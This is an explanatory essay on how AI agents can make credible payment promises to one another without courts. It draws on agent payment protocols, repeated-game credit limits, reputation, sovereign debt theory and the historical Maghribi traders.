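# How AI agents can make credible promises to one another without courts

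## What makes a promise believable when nobody can sue

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task with little supervision. It plans, uses software tools, buys what it needs and hands parts of the job to other agents. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. Agents mostly pay one another up front. That is enough for a cent's worth of data, but in much of commerce one side works first and collects payment later, so it needs a promise it can believe. A promise is credible if, when it falls due, its maker will find it best to keep it or will be unable to break it. Courts do a lot to make promises between people and companies credible, but they often do nothing for promises between agents, which need something else to make them credible.

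Suppose agent A cleans a dataset for agent B today on credit, and B promises to pay $100 in 30 days. The work costs A $90 in computing power and tools, and the clean data is worth $110 to B. If B pays, each such deal earns each agent $10.

### The deal as a game

| What happens | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses the job | $0 | $0 |
| A works, B pays | $10 | $10 |
| A works, B does not pay | −$90 | $110 |

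If A and B meet only once, and nothing outside the deal changes these numbers, we can predict the outcome by working backwards from day 30. B already has the data by then, and ends up with $10 if it pays and $110 if it doesn't, so it does best not to pay. A can work this out on day 1, so it turns the job down to avoid losing $90. Both end up with nothing, although the deal would have made them $20 better off in total. This happens even if B intends to pay when it makes the promise, because the promise doesn't change B's payoffs on day 30.

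However, A doesn't need to be certain that B will pay. If B pays with probability p, A expects to gain 100p − 90 dollars, so the job is worth taking when p is above 0.9, which is A's cost divided by the price. A seller of data already stored on a disk might spend only a few cents per extra sale and can tolerate many defaults, while a seller who must spend $99 to earn $100 needs the probability of payment to be above 0.99.

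Whoever acts last is tempted to cheat, so paying up front moves the temptation from B to A. If B pays the $100 first, A can deliver and keep $10, or deliver nothing and keep all $100. B foresees this and refuses to pay.

Each way to make B's promise believable changes B's payoffs on day 30, what A knows about B's choice, or who makes that choice. B can put future business at risk, so that if it defaults it loses later deals with A or with everyone who hears of the default. B can pledge money or another asset that it loses if it does not pay. B can give up the choice by leaving the $100 with a third party, or with a program that pays A when the work arrives. B can show A how it will decide by letting A read the program that will run on day 30. Or B can find someone else, such as a company or an insurer, who will pay if B does not.

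### Why a lawsuit is often no threat

A court would change the payoffs in the same table. If A could sue cheaply and collect, defaulting would cost B the $100 plus expenses, so paying would be B's best choice. This requires a defendant, a court with power over the defendant, and a claim worth more than the trouble of pursuing it.

The agent itself cannot be the defendant. Software is not a legal entity, so it can neither enter an agreement on its own account nor be liable under one, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) explains. The same is true in English law, which attributes an AI system's contracts to whoever deploys it, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have written this exclusion into statute, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and AI Frontiers'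 *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022. Both articles call these laws premature. But personhood alone would do little for A, because a judgment against an agent with no assets is worthless. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent able to sue and be sued in its own name would also need assets in that name that a court could seize.

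So A has to look for B's principal, and may not find one. Companies must register with a state before they can sue or answer suits in its courts, and Hadfield and Koh observe that agents have no comparable register. Whether A can find the principal depends largely on how B pays. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, contrast an agent that pays through a processor such as Stripe, which checks its customers' identities, with one that pays from a bare cryptocurrency wallet. The wallet doesn't lead A to a person, company or jurisdiction. The blockchain, a shared public ledger of transactions, proves that a certain key signed the payment, but not whose key it was. McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, which has an interest in new venues for disputes, but the observation about wallets doesn't depend on that interest. Even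 if A can name the principal, the principal may live abroad, and A would then need both a court with authority over the principal and someone to enforce the judgment.

A claim may also be too small to sue over. Let q be A's chance of winning and collecting, and k the cost of suing. A sues over $100 only if 100q is greater than k, so once the cost passes $100, A will not sue even if it is certain to win. B can work this out too, so the threat of a lawsuit leaves the table unchanged. For a debt of 50 cents, hardly any procedure involving a human could pay for itself. Pooling claims might help. In a discussion on Consumer Finance Monitor, McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman raise the prospect of class actions over errors that repeat across thousands or millions of automated transactions, but a class action also needs a defendant with a name and an address.

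Courts can enforce agents' promises when the principal is known and the sum is large enough. Under a US statute quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), a contract remains valid even if an "electronic agent" formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Judges have discretion over when to attribute an action to that person. McCormack and Hoffman add that a principal who accepts a deal after the fact can be bound by it, a rule called ratification. Principals also can't reliably avoid liability by calling the software independent. When Air Canada tried this over a chatbot's statements, the tribunal treated the chatbot as "an interactive component" of the airline's website, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

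Even here, A has to prove what B agreed to. According to Fisher and McCormack, if each agent keeps its own log of the terms and the logs differ, neither log takes precedence, and agents currently have no neutral record to consult.

### How agents pay now

Existing payment systems mostly avoid the problem by never letting a debt arise between agents.

Ordinary card payments work poorly for small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, and settlement times of one to three business days. The fee is $3.20 on the $100 job, about a third of A's margin, and thirty times the price of a one-cent data request.

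The main alternative is x402, an open standard that Coinbase developed and then gave to a foundation, which launched under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. It puts the payment inside a web request. HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and servers communicate, has a status code 402, "Payment Required", and x402 supplies the missing rules for how to respond to it. The documentation in Cloudflare's *x402* gives the sequence:

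1. The agent requests a resource, such as a page or a database query.
2. The server returns code 402 with the price, the accepted token, the network and the seller's address.
3. The agent signs a payment on those terms and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually through a service called a facilitator, which checks and submits the transaction without holding the money.
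5. The server returns the resource, with a confirmation of payment.

The payment is normally in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. According to Coinbase, payments settle in about a second, and its facilitator has processed more than 100 million of them, charging $0.001 for each one after the first thousand in a month. Cloudflare and Amazon's AWS can enforce payment on their own networks, so unpaid requests never reach the seller's server (InfoQ, 2026).

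None of this lets B owe A anything. The buyer needs a funded balance before it starts. Coinbase describes the ordinary payments as irreversible, with no chargebacks, and a refund is a second transfer that the seller chooses to make. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes the three payment schemes in the standard. Under "exact", the buyer authorises the price. Under "upto", it authorises a ceiling, and the seller charges for actual use. Under "batch-settlement", it makes a deposit and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers together. The deposit already covers the vouchers, so they aren't IOUs. In all three schemes, who gets the money depends on the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounting, and there is no hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. The competing Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe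 and the blockchain project Tempo, works the same way in its basic "charge" flow. According to MPP's *Refunds* page, funds move as soon as the client pays, and any refund happens outside the protocol.

The buyer therefore carries the risk that A carried in the table. This is tolerable for metered services, because a buyer who pays a cent for a useless answer loses only that cent and can go elsewhere. The loss is harder to accept on a $100 job, so developers have begun to add escrow for purchases of that kind. A third party or a program holds the payment until the agreed conditions are met.

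A proposal closer to credit is the "deferred" scheme that Allen, Whiteside and colleagues set out for Cloudflare in September 2025, in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*. The agent signs a commitment to pay, the server delivers at once, and settlement follows later, perhaps in one daily sum. As of August 2026, Mohammadkhani and colleagues still listed it as a proposal. The signature proves that the agent made the promise but gives it no reason to keep it. In Cloudflare's own trial with web crawlers, software that collects pages in bulk, the assurance came from the credit card or bank account that each crawler's operator had connected for Cloudflare to charge at the end of the day.

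The card networks start from that kind of identified customer. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard began its Agent Pay programme the same year. In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which gives each agent a credential and guarantees settlement across cards, bank accounts and stablecoins. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop approves its agent's plan for a website and sets a spending limit, funded by a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility. The agent pays suppliers with vouchers, which they later submit in bulk for settlement. The suppliers work before the cash arrives, but they rely on Mastercard's promise. Any credit belongs to the coffee shop, so an agent without such a customer behind it gets none.

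The two families of payment are also merging. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Mastercard built its tool on x402, which can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. Agents' payments were still a small fraction of commerce in June 2026, according to Weiss (2026) in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*. By late October, Mastercard's product chief told Roberts that the market had reached "a bit of a turning point", as mass-market personal agents began to shop for their users. Faster shopping does not make B's promise any more believable to A if A cannot identify B.

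### What "copyable" and "anonymous" mean

An agent's counterparties (the other parties to its deals) recognise it by its account, which can be a name, a cryptographic key or an entry in a registry. An instance, which is one process of an AI model with its own memory and instructions, runs behind the account. The words "copyable" and "anonymous" cover five separate facts about accounts and instances, and an arrangement may work despite one of these facts but fail because of another.

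1. **New accounts are nearly free.** Anyone who generates a pair of cryptographic keys has an identity on a blockchain and can trade at once, without anybody's approval, as Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, explains. Paying by x402 takes no more than a wallet. After cheating A, B can return within a minute under a name that A has never seen.

2. **One party can run many accounts.** Economists and computer scientists call these Sybil identities when the party conceals the connection. Fisher and McCormack warn that agents can create synthetic identities at scale and build reputations out of manufactured history. Ten apparently satisfied customers of B may all be B.

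3. **One model stands behind many accounts.** Unrelated companies can each run copies of the same model, meaning instances that start from the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Nobody need be coordinating them for their choices to be alike. Hadfield and Koh raise this as a source of errors that do not average out. If A extends credit to ten such agents, a weakness that makes one default may make all ten default, and A has spread its risk less than the number of accounts suggests.

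4. **The model behind an account can change unseen.** A key signs whatever its holder submits. B's principal can install a cheaper model or rewrite its instructions overnight while the key and the record stay the same, so that A's evidence of good conduct concerns a program that no longer runs. An agent's own statement about its model proves little. Attestation, which is cryptographic or hardware evidence of which program is running, can prove more: Xu describes secure areas of a processor that certify that the code executed matches an expected digital fingerprint.

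5. **The operator can erase memory or sell the account.** An instance without its memory may have no information about the debt, even though the account is unchanged. A buyer who acquires the key acquires the good record too, without having done any of the work that earned it. Hadfield and Koh note that agents might erase or falsify their records if nobody builds robust record-keeping, and they ask whether agents should be free to trade those records in a "market for reputation".

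Companies can do some of this too. They change managers, sell brands and set up subsidiaries, but each step takes time and paperwork and can usually be traced to a person. Registering every agent to an accountable person, one option Hadfield and Koh consider, would make new accounts harder to open and hidden groups of accounts harder to run. That person could still replace the agent's model or wipe its memory the next day.

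## Credit backed by future business with the same partner

In the one-off deal, B keeps the $100 on day 30 because A has nothing further to offer it. But if A and B expect to do a similar job every month, A might stop working for B after a missed payment. B would still gain $100 by defaulting, but it would lose a supplier whose work earns it $10 a month.

### How much debt future business can support

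Let v be B's profit per deal. B's discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a dollar gained one deal from now. A dollar gained two deals from now is worth δ², and so on. The future business that B keeps by paying is therefore worth

vδ + vδ² + vδ³ + … = vδ/(1 − δ).

This sum is B's continuation value. B does best to repay a debt D if

D ≤ vδ/(1 − δ).

With v = $10, B repays $100 only if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The same condition gives A a credit limit for each value of δ:

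| δ | Largest debt B will repay |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 |
| 0.8 | $40 |
| 0.9 | $90 |
| 0.95 | $190 |
| 0.99 | $990 |

The limit rises steeply as δ approaches 1, so small errors in estimating δ lead to large errors in lending. If A estimates δ at 0.95 when it is really 0.8, A will lend almost five times as much as it should.

The discount factor, δ, covers both interest and the chance that the two stop dealing, as it does in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023). Interest hardly matters over a month, since at 5% a year, a dollar next month is worth 99.6 cents today. A further 5% monthly chance that A and B part for some unrelated reason lowers δ to about 0.946 and the limit to about $176.

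Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, because each side does best to keep it as long as the other does. A's threat to stop is also believable, because refusing the work is A's best choice if it expects B to default on every later debt. But v must be how much more B profits from dealing with A than from its next best option. If another agent offers B the same job on the same credit, B loses nothing if A stops.

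### Why a known last deal ruins the arrangement

Suppose A agrees to do ten jobs for B on credit, and both know that there will be no eleventh. After the tenth job, B has no future business to protect, so it will not pay, and A will refuse that job. B then has nothing to gain by paying for the ninth job, since A will refuse the tenth either way, so A refuses the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, so A never extends credit.

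*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) applies this argument to firms that promise high quality. If customers know a firm's last period of production, no price is high enough to keep the firm honest. An uncertain end avoids the problem because B still has a chance of further business to lose at every due date. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, after each round another follows with probability δ.

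An uncertain end can support credit only if there is no date by which both partners are sure that dealing will be over. If A and B know that their last deal will come within the next twelve months, they know that no deal will follow month twelve, and the unravelling can start there. The chance of another deal must also be large enough. If a fair coin toss decides whether they deal again, δ = 0.5, which supports only $10 of credit.

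### Mistakes call for limited punishment

So far A has cut B off for good after one missed payment. That is wasteful when payments can fail by accident. Suppose that in 2% of months a software fault sends B's $100 to the wrong address. B loses the money, A doesn't receive it, and A can't tell whether there was a fault or B is lying. With δ = 0.95, the relationship would be worth $200 to B, counting the current month's profit, if payments never failed. It is worth only about $145 if A ends it after the first failure.

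A could suspend B for a fixed time instead. The suspension must be long enough that B would rather pay than be suspended, which for a $100 debt means 22 months. This raises the relationship's value to about $159. Smaller debts allow shorter suspensions. If B owes only $50 a month and still makes $10, seven months is enough, and the relationship is worth about $179.

If A can find out why a payment failed, it may not need to punish accidents. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) distinguishes defaults that a government's circumstances excuse from unjustified repudiation. In the model's equilibrium, governments sometimes default excusably but never repudiate, because a trustworthy reputation is worth more to them than the money they would save. A blockchain can show A that B's money went to the wrong address, but not whether B sent it there on purpose.

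### Paying extra for honesty

A trader with no future profit to lose has no reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler start from a competitive market in which the price just covers the cost of good work. A seller who cheats makes a one-time gain and loses no future profit, so every seller cheats, and customers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality. To get good work, customers must pay more than it costs to produce. Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money" that customers pay to get what the seller promised.

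Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1983, derives the size of the premium. Let c be the cost of good work, c₀ the cost of the worst work that a buyer can't detect in advance, and r the interest rate per deal, equal to (1 − δ)/δ. A seller who is paid the price p in advance makes p − c on every deal if it stays honest, and p − c₀ once if it cheats. Honesty pays if

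p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose B pays A in advance for the data cleaning. Good work costs A $90, and a sloppy job that looks fine at first costs $40. At δ = 0.95 the premium is $2.63, so B should pay at least $92.63. At δ = 0.8 the price must be at least $102.50. If A could also take the payment and deliver nothing, spending nothing, the price at δ = 0.8 would have to be at least $112.50. That is more than the data is worth to B, so they would not trade.

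The premium also grows with the time it takes to discover cheating. If B notices sloppy work only after six deals, A can collect six times before it loses B, and the premium at δ = 0.95 rises from $2.63 to about $18. In Shapiro's model, the premium is also higher when customers are forgiving, so a buyer who wants to forgive mistakes must pay more for honesty.

When A works first and bills later, B is the one making a promise, so B must expect enough profit from future deals to make paying worthwhile. At a price P, B earns 110 − P on each deal, and the repayment condition simplifies to P ≤ 110δ. At δ = 0.85, A can't safily bill $100, but it can bill $93.50, because B would then lose $16.50 a month in future profit by not paying. If δ is below 9/11, about 0.82, no price both covers A's costs and gives B enough reason to pay.

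In Klein and Leffler's model, competitors can't undercut a seller who earns a premium, because customers know that a seller with a lower price has too little to lose by cheating. Competition instead leads sellers to spend on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a sign or a logo, and these serve as collateral. In Shapiro's version, newcomers pay for their reputation by doing good work at the price of bad work until customers know them. With the figures above, A would lose $50 on its first job, and at δ = 0.8 the later premiums of $12.50 a deal would just repay this with interest. Machinery that is hard to resell can also serve as collateral, but an agent that rents its computing power by the hour has little such machinery to lose.

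Both models work only if customers can recognise a cheat. Klein and Leffler assume that a firm that has lost its customers can't re-enter the industry under a new name, which is a large assumption for agents that can easily open new accounts.

### Why strangers start with small debts

If A has no way to warn others, B can default on A and ask the next supplier for the same credit. Ghosh and Ray study a market like this, in which new partners are easy to find and know nothing about each other's past. They show that B repays only if it would lose at least as much by starting again with someone else as it would gain by cheating. If every new relationship begins with full credit, B loses nothing by starting again, so it has no reason to repay.

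The remedy is to make the start of every relationship unattractive. If each new supplier puts B through a trial period in which B earns nothing, and allows it $100 of credit only afterwards, B loses profit whenever it has to start again. At δ = 0.95, a trial of 15 deals is long enough to prevent default, because the profit B would lose is worth about $102 today, more than the $100 it would keep. With a trial of 14 deals, B would lose only about $97, so it would default.

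Ghosh and Ray point out a weakness in this solution. Once A and B have met, both would do better to skip the trial, since the trials that other suppliers impose are enough to deter B from defaulting. But if every pair skips the trial, B can again default without penalty.

Doubt about whether a new partner will repay solves this problem. Suppose 30% of strangers will never repay anything. A loses $20 on average by giving a stranger a $100 job on credit. On a $1 job that costs it 90 cents, A loses only 20 cents on average and has a 70% chance of finding a partner worth $10 a month. A therefore has its own reason to start with a small trial job. Ghosh and Ray find that if the market has enough of these habitual cheats, what is best for each pair no longer conflicts with what keeps the market honest. *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets* (Ghosh and Ray, 2016) applies the same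 reasoning to lenders, who set tighter limits for new borrowers and sometimes charge them higher interest. If too few borrowers are habitual defaulters, tight limits are not enough, and some borrowers must also be excluded at random.

The economist Joel Watson modelled partners who jointly choose how fast to raise the stakes. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) shows that starting small is the only outcome that survives a strong test of whether the partners would want to rewrite their plan. *Starting Small and Commitment* adds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate, however pessimistic they are about each other at first, if the stakes start low enough.

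In a survey cited by *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999), American buyers in developing countries often began with small orders for a simple product and let the relationship build. They mainly wanted to know whether a supplier was competent, which is also the question in the paper's model. The model predicts trial orders when a supplier looks only moderately promising and a replacement is hard to find, so an agent that can find another supplier in seconds may drop a doubtful one. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of Kenyan rose exporters as evidence that older relationships carry more weight. When political violence disrupted supply, the exporters cut deliveries less to the clients they had dealt with longest.

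A small trial catches only impatient cheats, because a patient one will repay $1 in order to default on $100 later. The repayment condition must therefore still hold each time the credit increases. Changing partners also weakens the incentive to repay. In tests with language models, Tewolde and colleagues found that repetition produced far less cooperation when partners varied.

### The defaulter who pays in advance

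All of this assumes that losing access to credit hurts. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that for a government it may not. Creditors can do little to a government through the courts, so economists had often explained repayment by reputation: a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones because a defaulter could never borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff observed that a defaulter can still save, and can still buy insurance that it pays for in advance. Their argument runs as follows, leaving interest aside at first:

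1. Under an honest plan, the country's debt rises and falls, and at some point it reaches its highest level. Call this $100.
2. The country defaults at that point. Whenever the honest plan would have required a repayment, it now puts the same money into savings. Whenever the plan would have let it borrow, it draws on the savings.
3. Its savings always equal $100 minus the debt it would have had. If the debt would have gone from 100 to 70, back to 100 and then to 40, the savings go from 0 to 30, back to 0 and then to 60. They never fall below zero, because $100 was the peak, so the country never needs to borrow.
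4. The country can spend as much in every year as the honest plan allowed. It also keeps the interest it would have paid on the $100, so defaulting leaves it better off.
5. Lenders foresee this and won't let the debt reach $100. A lower figure then becomes the peak, and the same argument applies to it, until lenders won't lend at all.

If the country can't predict which years will be bad, it can use the money it didn't repay to buy insurance that pays out in those years. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that, under fairly general conditions, a reputation for repayment can't support lending to small countries, which must instead be backed by direct sanctions, such as interference with a defaulter's trade.

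The argument applies to A and B. On day 30, B has $100. It defaults and uses the money to pay in advance for the next job, from A or from someone else. The data is worth $110, so B keeps $10 and spends $100 on the job after that. It makes the same $10 a month as before, and when the dealing ends it has $100 more than if it had repaid A. A could refuse B's advance payments, but it would give up $10 a month, and another seller could take the money.

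So B loses only the part of its profit on each deal that comes from buying on credit. If buying on credit is worth $1 a month more to B than paying in advance, v is $1, and the limit at δ = 0.95 is $19 instead of $190. To support a $100 debt, δ would have to be above 0.99. Starting with a small limit and raising it doesn't solve this either. B has a reason to wait while the limit is rising, but it will default when the limit stops rising.

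The main reply is that anyone who takes B's money before delivering is also making a promise, and without courts that promise needs support too. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998) models a world in which no outsider enforces anything on either side. It finds that the gains the parties expect from their relationship can be enough to keep everyone cooperating, including rival lenders who might otherwise serve a defaulter. They cooperate under the threat that others may cheat a cheater in turn. B can't fall back on advance payment if sellers feel free to keep a defaulter's money.

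Even without that threat, credit protects a buyer against bad suppliers, because the buyer can check the work before paying. Suppose that sellers paid in advance fail to deliver 5% of the time, while A always delivers when it is paid afterward. B then earns an average of $4.50 a deal by paying in advance and $10 by buying on credit. If B defaulted and lost its credit, it would earn $5.50 less on each later deal. At δ = 0.95, that loss supports a debt of up to $104.50.

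For agents, Bulow and Rogoff's objection is therefore strongest in the market for standard data and computing. Agents already pay for these in advance through x402, and a buyer can test a seller with a one-cent request. The objection is weaker for long or unusual jobs, where paying first is risky.

### What changes for AI agents

Agents can deal with each other every few seconds, so the chance that a relationship ends between one deal and the next is tiny. Suppose an agent buys a 10-cent lookup every minute and makes one cent of profit on each. If it expects the relationship to last 30 days, δ per deal is about 0.99998 and its continuation value is about $432. The seller could let it settle once a day, because a full day's lookups cost only $144.

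When interest is negligible, continuation value is roughly the profit per day times the number of days the relationship will probably last, so splitting the same business into smaller, more frequent trades leaves it almost unchanged. But splitting does reduce the debt outstanding at any moment. At δ = 0.8 a month, B will not repay $100 for a whole job. If A delivers the data in ten parts spread over the month and bills $10 for each, δ per part is about 0.98, and B's continuation value is about $44, far more than the $10 it owes. This works only if each part is useful without the rest.

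The relationship may also be shorter than it looks, because an operator can shut an agent down at any time. A credit limit that was safe when the seller granted it can then be far too high by the time the debt falls due. Suppose the agent that buys lookups learns at noon that its operator will shut it down at midnight. It owes $72 for the morning, and the rest of the day's business will earn it $7.20, so it does best not to pay. If the seller also knows about the shutdown, it should ask for payment in advance from then on. If only the buyer knows, the seller loses the $72.

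An agent's profits go to its principal, so B's principal loses if A stops trading with B. If the principal replaces B with another agent that keeps buying from A, it still has that business to lose, so it has a reason to make the new agent honour B's debts. It no longer has that reason if it closes the whole project.

A change of model is harder to deal with, because B keeps trading through the same account. If A can detect the change, it can treat the new model as a stranger and allow it only small debts again. If not, A has to allow for a possible change in advance. On the $100 job, A can tolerate non-payment at most 10% of the time. A 5% monthly chance of sudden shutdown and a 2% chance of a misdirected payment would leave only about 3% for the risk that a new model won't pay.

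## Punishment by a whole trading community

If B defaults and can find another supplier the next day, it loses little when A refuses to deal with it again. It would lose much more if every supplier refused. Economists call it multilateral punishment when many traders refuse to deal with someone who cheated one of them.

Suppose B buys a job every month from each of ten suppliers, including A, and earns $10 on each job. At δ = 0.8, B's future business with A is worth $40, so B would default on a $100 debt to A if only A would stop dealing with it. If all ten suppliers would drop B for cheating any one of them, B would lose $400 in future business by defaulting, so it pays A.

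However, that $400 has to cover everything B owes. If B owes $100 to each of the ten, it can default on all of them on the same day and keep $1,000. Suppliers who rely on one another's threats therefore need to know B's total debt as well as whether it has cheated before.

### Overseas agents in the eleventh century

The historical case economists cite most often is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim west, mainly North Africa west of Egypt, who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat, now Old Cairo, could save himself a voyage by sending his flax to Palermo and having another trader sell it there. But that trader could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the owner, far away, would struggle to tell theft from a bad market.

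Most of these agents worked without a wage. They usually acted under a *suhba*, an informal agreement in which a trader who asked for a service owed one of equal value in return (Bernstein, *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, 2019). Neither side could sue the other over the agreement.

Historians know about these dealings almost entirely from the Cairo Geniza, the storeroom of a Fustat synagogue where people put discarded papers that might contain the name of God. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economic historian Avner Greif used these papers to argue that the Maghribis formed a "coalition". Members hired only other members as agents, and never anyone who had cheated a member. If a cheat went on trading for himself, other members could cheat him without losing their reputation. In Kletzer and Wright's model, lenders use much the same rule to keep a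 defaulter from finding new credit.

### Why a merchant would turn a cheat away

A merchant who shuns an agent for cheating somebody else may be giving up useful help. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) set out a model in which the merchant has a selfish reason to shun the cheat, because an agent whom nobody else will hire needs higher pay to stay honest.

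In a simplified version, an agent earns w more per period than he could in other work. If he steals once instead of collecting that pay, he gets g. A known cheat has a chance h of finding a new merchant in each period. Assume that honest agents always find work and that a cheat who finds a new merchant starts afresh.

1. An honest agent earns w in every period, which is worth w/(1 − δ) today.
2. A cheat takes g now and then has to look for work. From the next period on, his prospects are worth only h/(1 − δ + δh) times those of an honest agent, because he may have to wait.
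3. Honesty pays if w/(1 − δ) is at least g plus δ times the cheat's later prospects. This simplifies to

w ≥ g(1 − δ + δh).

If an agent can steal $100 and δ is 0.95, the pay that keeps him honest depends heavily on h:

| A known cheat's chance of finding work each period | Lowest pay that keeps an agent honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | $100.00 |
| 50% | $52.50 |
| 10% | $14.50 |
| 0% | $5.00 |

If cheats find new work at once, a merchant can keep his agent honest only by paying him as much in every period as the agent could steal. If nobody hires cheats, a twentieth of that is enough, so merchants can afford to use agents for much smaller ventures.

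Merchants as a group gain from shunning cheats, but each merchant also needs his own reason to do so. Suppose that in any period 20% of posts end through nobody's fault, such as when trade routes shift. An honest agent moves straight to another merchant, so he still has his whole career to lose by cheating, and $5 keeps him honest. A known cheat has only his present post to lose, because no one else will hire him when it ends. He therefore discounts the next period by a factor of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 instead of 0.95, and it takes $24 to keep him honest. A merchant saves $19 by hiring the honest agent instead.

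Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, points out that the threat to shun a cheat is believable in this model even though the cheat is no worse a person than anyone else and nobody punishes a merchant who hires him. The threat rests on what merchants expect of one another. If they expect others not to hire the cheat, he has less to lose than an honest agent and costs more to employ, so each merchant has a reason to turn him away. They would lose that reason if they expected others to hire him. A community can settle into either set of expectations. Greif argues that the Maghribis expected shunning, whereas merchants in Genoa expected only the victim and those close to him to react, and relied more on courts and on long-lasting ties with their agents.

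The same reasoning applies to B's credit. If B has a clean record and ten suppliers, it has $400 to lose at δ = 0.8. If the other nine have already stopped trading with it, B has only the $40 from trading with A to lose, so A should refuse to let it owe $100, even if B has never cheated A.

### The dispute over the evidence

The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie think the coalition never existed. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), they point out that the Maghribis could go to Jewish courts and, if those failed, to Muslim ones, and that Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Two traders who cooperated informally usually also had at least one formal partnership, which set out each partner's investment and share of the profit. The Maghribis also did business with outsiders, which a closed coalition would have ruled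 out.

Greif replies that he never denied the Maghribis used courts, and that the question is what kept distant agents honest. Of the 745 documents in the main published collection, 29 are court papers. Only 12 of those concern trade, and six of the 12 are contracts, so at most six documents, or 0.8% of the collection, could come from trade disputes. Together, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain four lawsuits in which one Maghribi sued another over agency. They name six to ten Muslim agents and partners, in a sample with at least 550 Maghribi ones, so fewer than 2% were Muslim. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, by contrast, people from outside the city handled at least 18% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents.

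The counts may be misleading if the storeroom preserved an unusual selection of papers. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that documents for Muslim courts were in Arabic script and so were less likely to end up in a store for Hebrew writings. Greif answers that the store holds many papers in Arabic script, and that legal records are its largest group of historical documents. Many of these records concern marriages, houses and inheritances. He also compares agency disputes with cases about the estates of agents who died abroad, which always went to court. There are 13 estate cases and only six agency disputes, even though each trader left just one estate and might act as an agent hundreds of times.

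This is good evidence that lawsuits over agency were rare, but it can't show why. Agents might have kept their promises because they feared the courts, leaving little to sue over. Greif accepts this, and looks at how well the courts worked when traders used them. The courts awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments, and they had trouble finding agents who moved away. In 1085, the merchant Yahūda ben Mūsā pursued a former partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money for about ten years. A court this slow would not have frightened many agents, although this is only one case.

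The two sides also disagree about five sets of letters that Greif regards as direct evidence of punishment by the group. One set concerns Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He wrote to a former associate, complaining that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody in the region would go into partnership with him. Edwards and Ogilvie read one passage as proof that his accusers had gone to a court of law. According to Greif, the word in the original, *majlis*, can mean any hall where people gather. The accusation damaged Abūn's business but did not end it. Bernstein finds that four years later he was still corresponding with two of the merchants whose opinion he had feared.

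In another case, Khallūf ben Mūsā sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain, which no law required him to do, even though he planned to reduce his dealings with this associate. Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation among other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted an easy end to an unhappy partnership. Both explanations are plausible.

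The case of Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, shows how courts and gossip could work together. A merchant in Fustat accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale and appealed to the court several times without getting the money. The merchant then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. A formal power of attorney against Yaḥyā brought news of the accusation to Tunisia, which turned people there against him and led those who owed him money to withhold it.

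In the 2012 version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a "web of trusted business associates" that helped to enforce contracts informally. Greif says that courts helped to define misconduct and make it public. They still disagree about how much informal enforcement and the courts each mattered, and about whether the group was closed. But the letters support a more modest conclusion that neither side now denies: traders heard about misconduct in distant places, and an accused man could lose business with people he had never wronged.

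### How the news travelled

The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein offers an explanation that doesn't require a closed coalition. Drawing on more than 200 of the letters, she argues that the traders formed a small-world network, in which most people know their neighbours well and a few have contacts far away. In each port, the traders met at the synagogue, at auctions and in the market, so local gossip spread easily. A handful of large merchants, such as Ibn Awkal and Nahray ben Nissim in Fustat, wrote to several agents in each of the main ports. Most ports also had a Merchants' Representative, who ran a warehouse, handled the mail and settled disputes. Through these contacts, a trader in Tunisia could find out about someone in Egypt by asking only one or two people.

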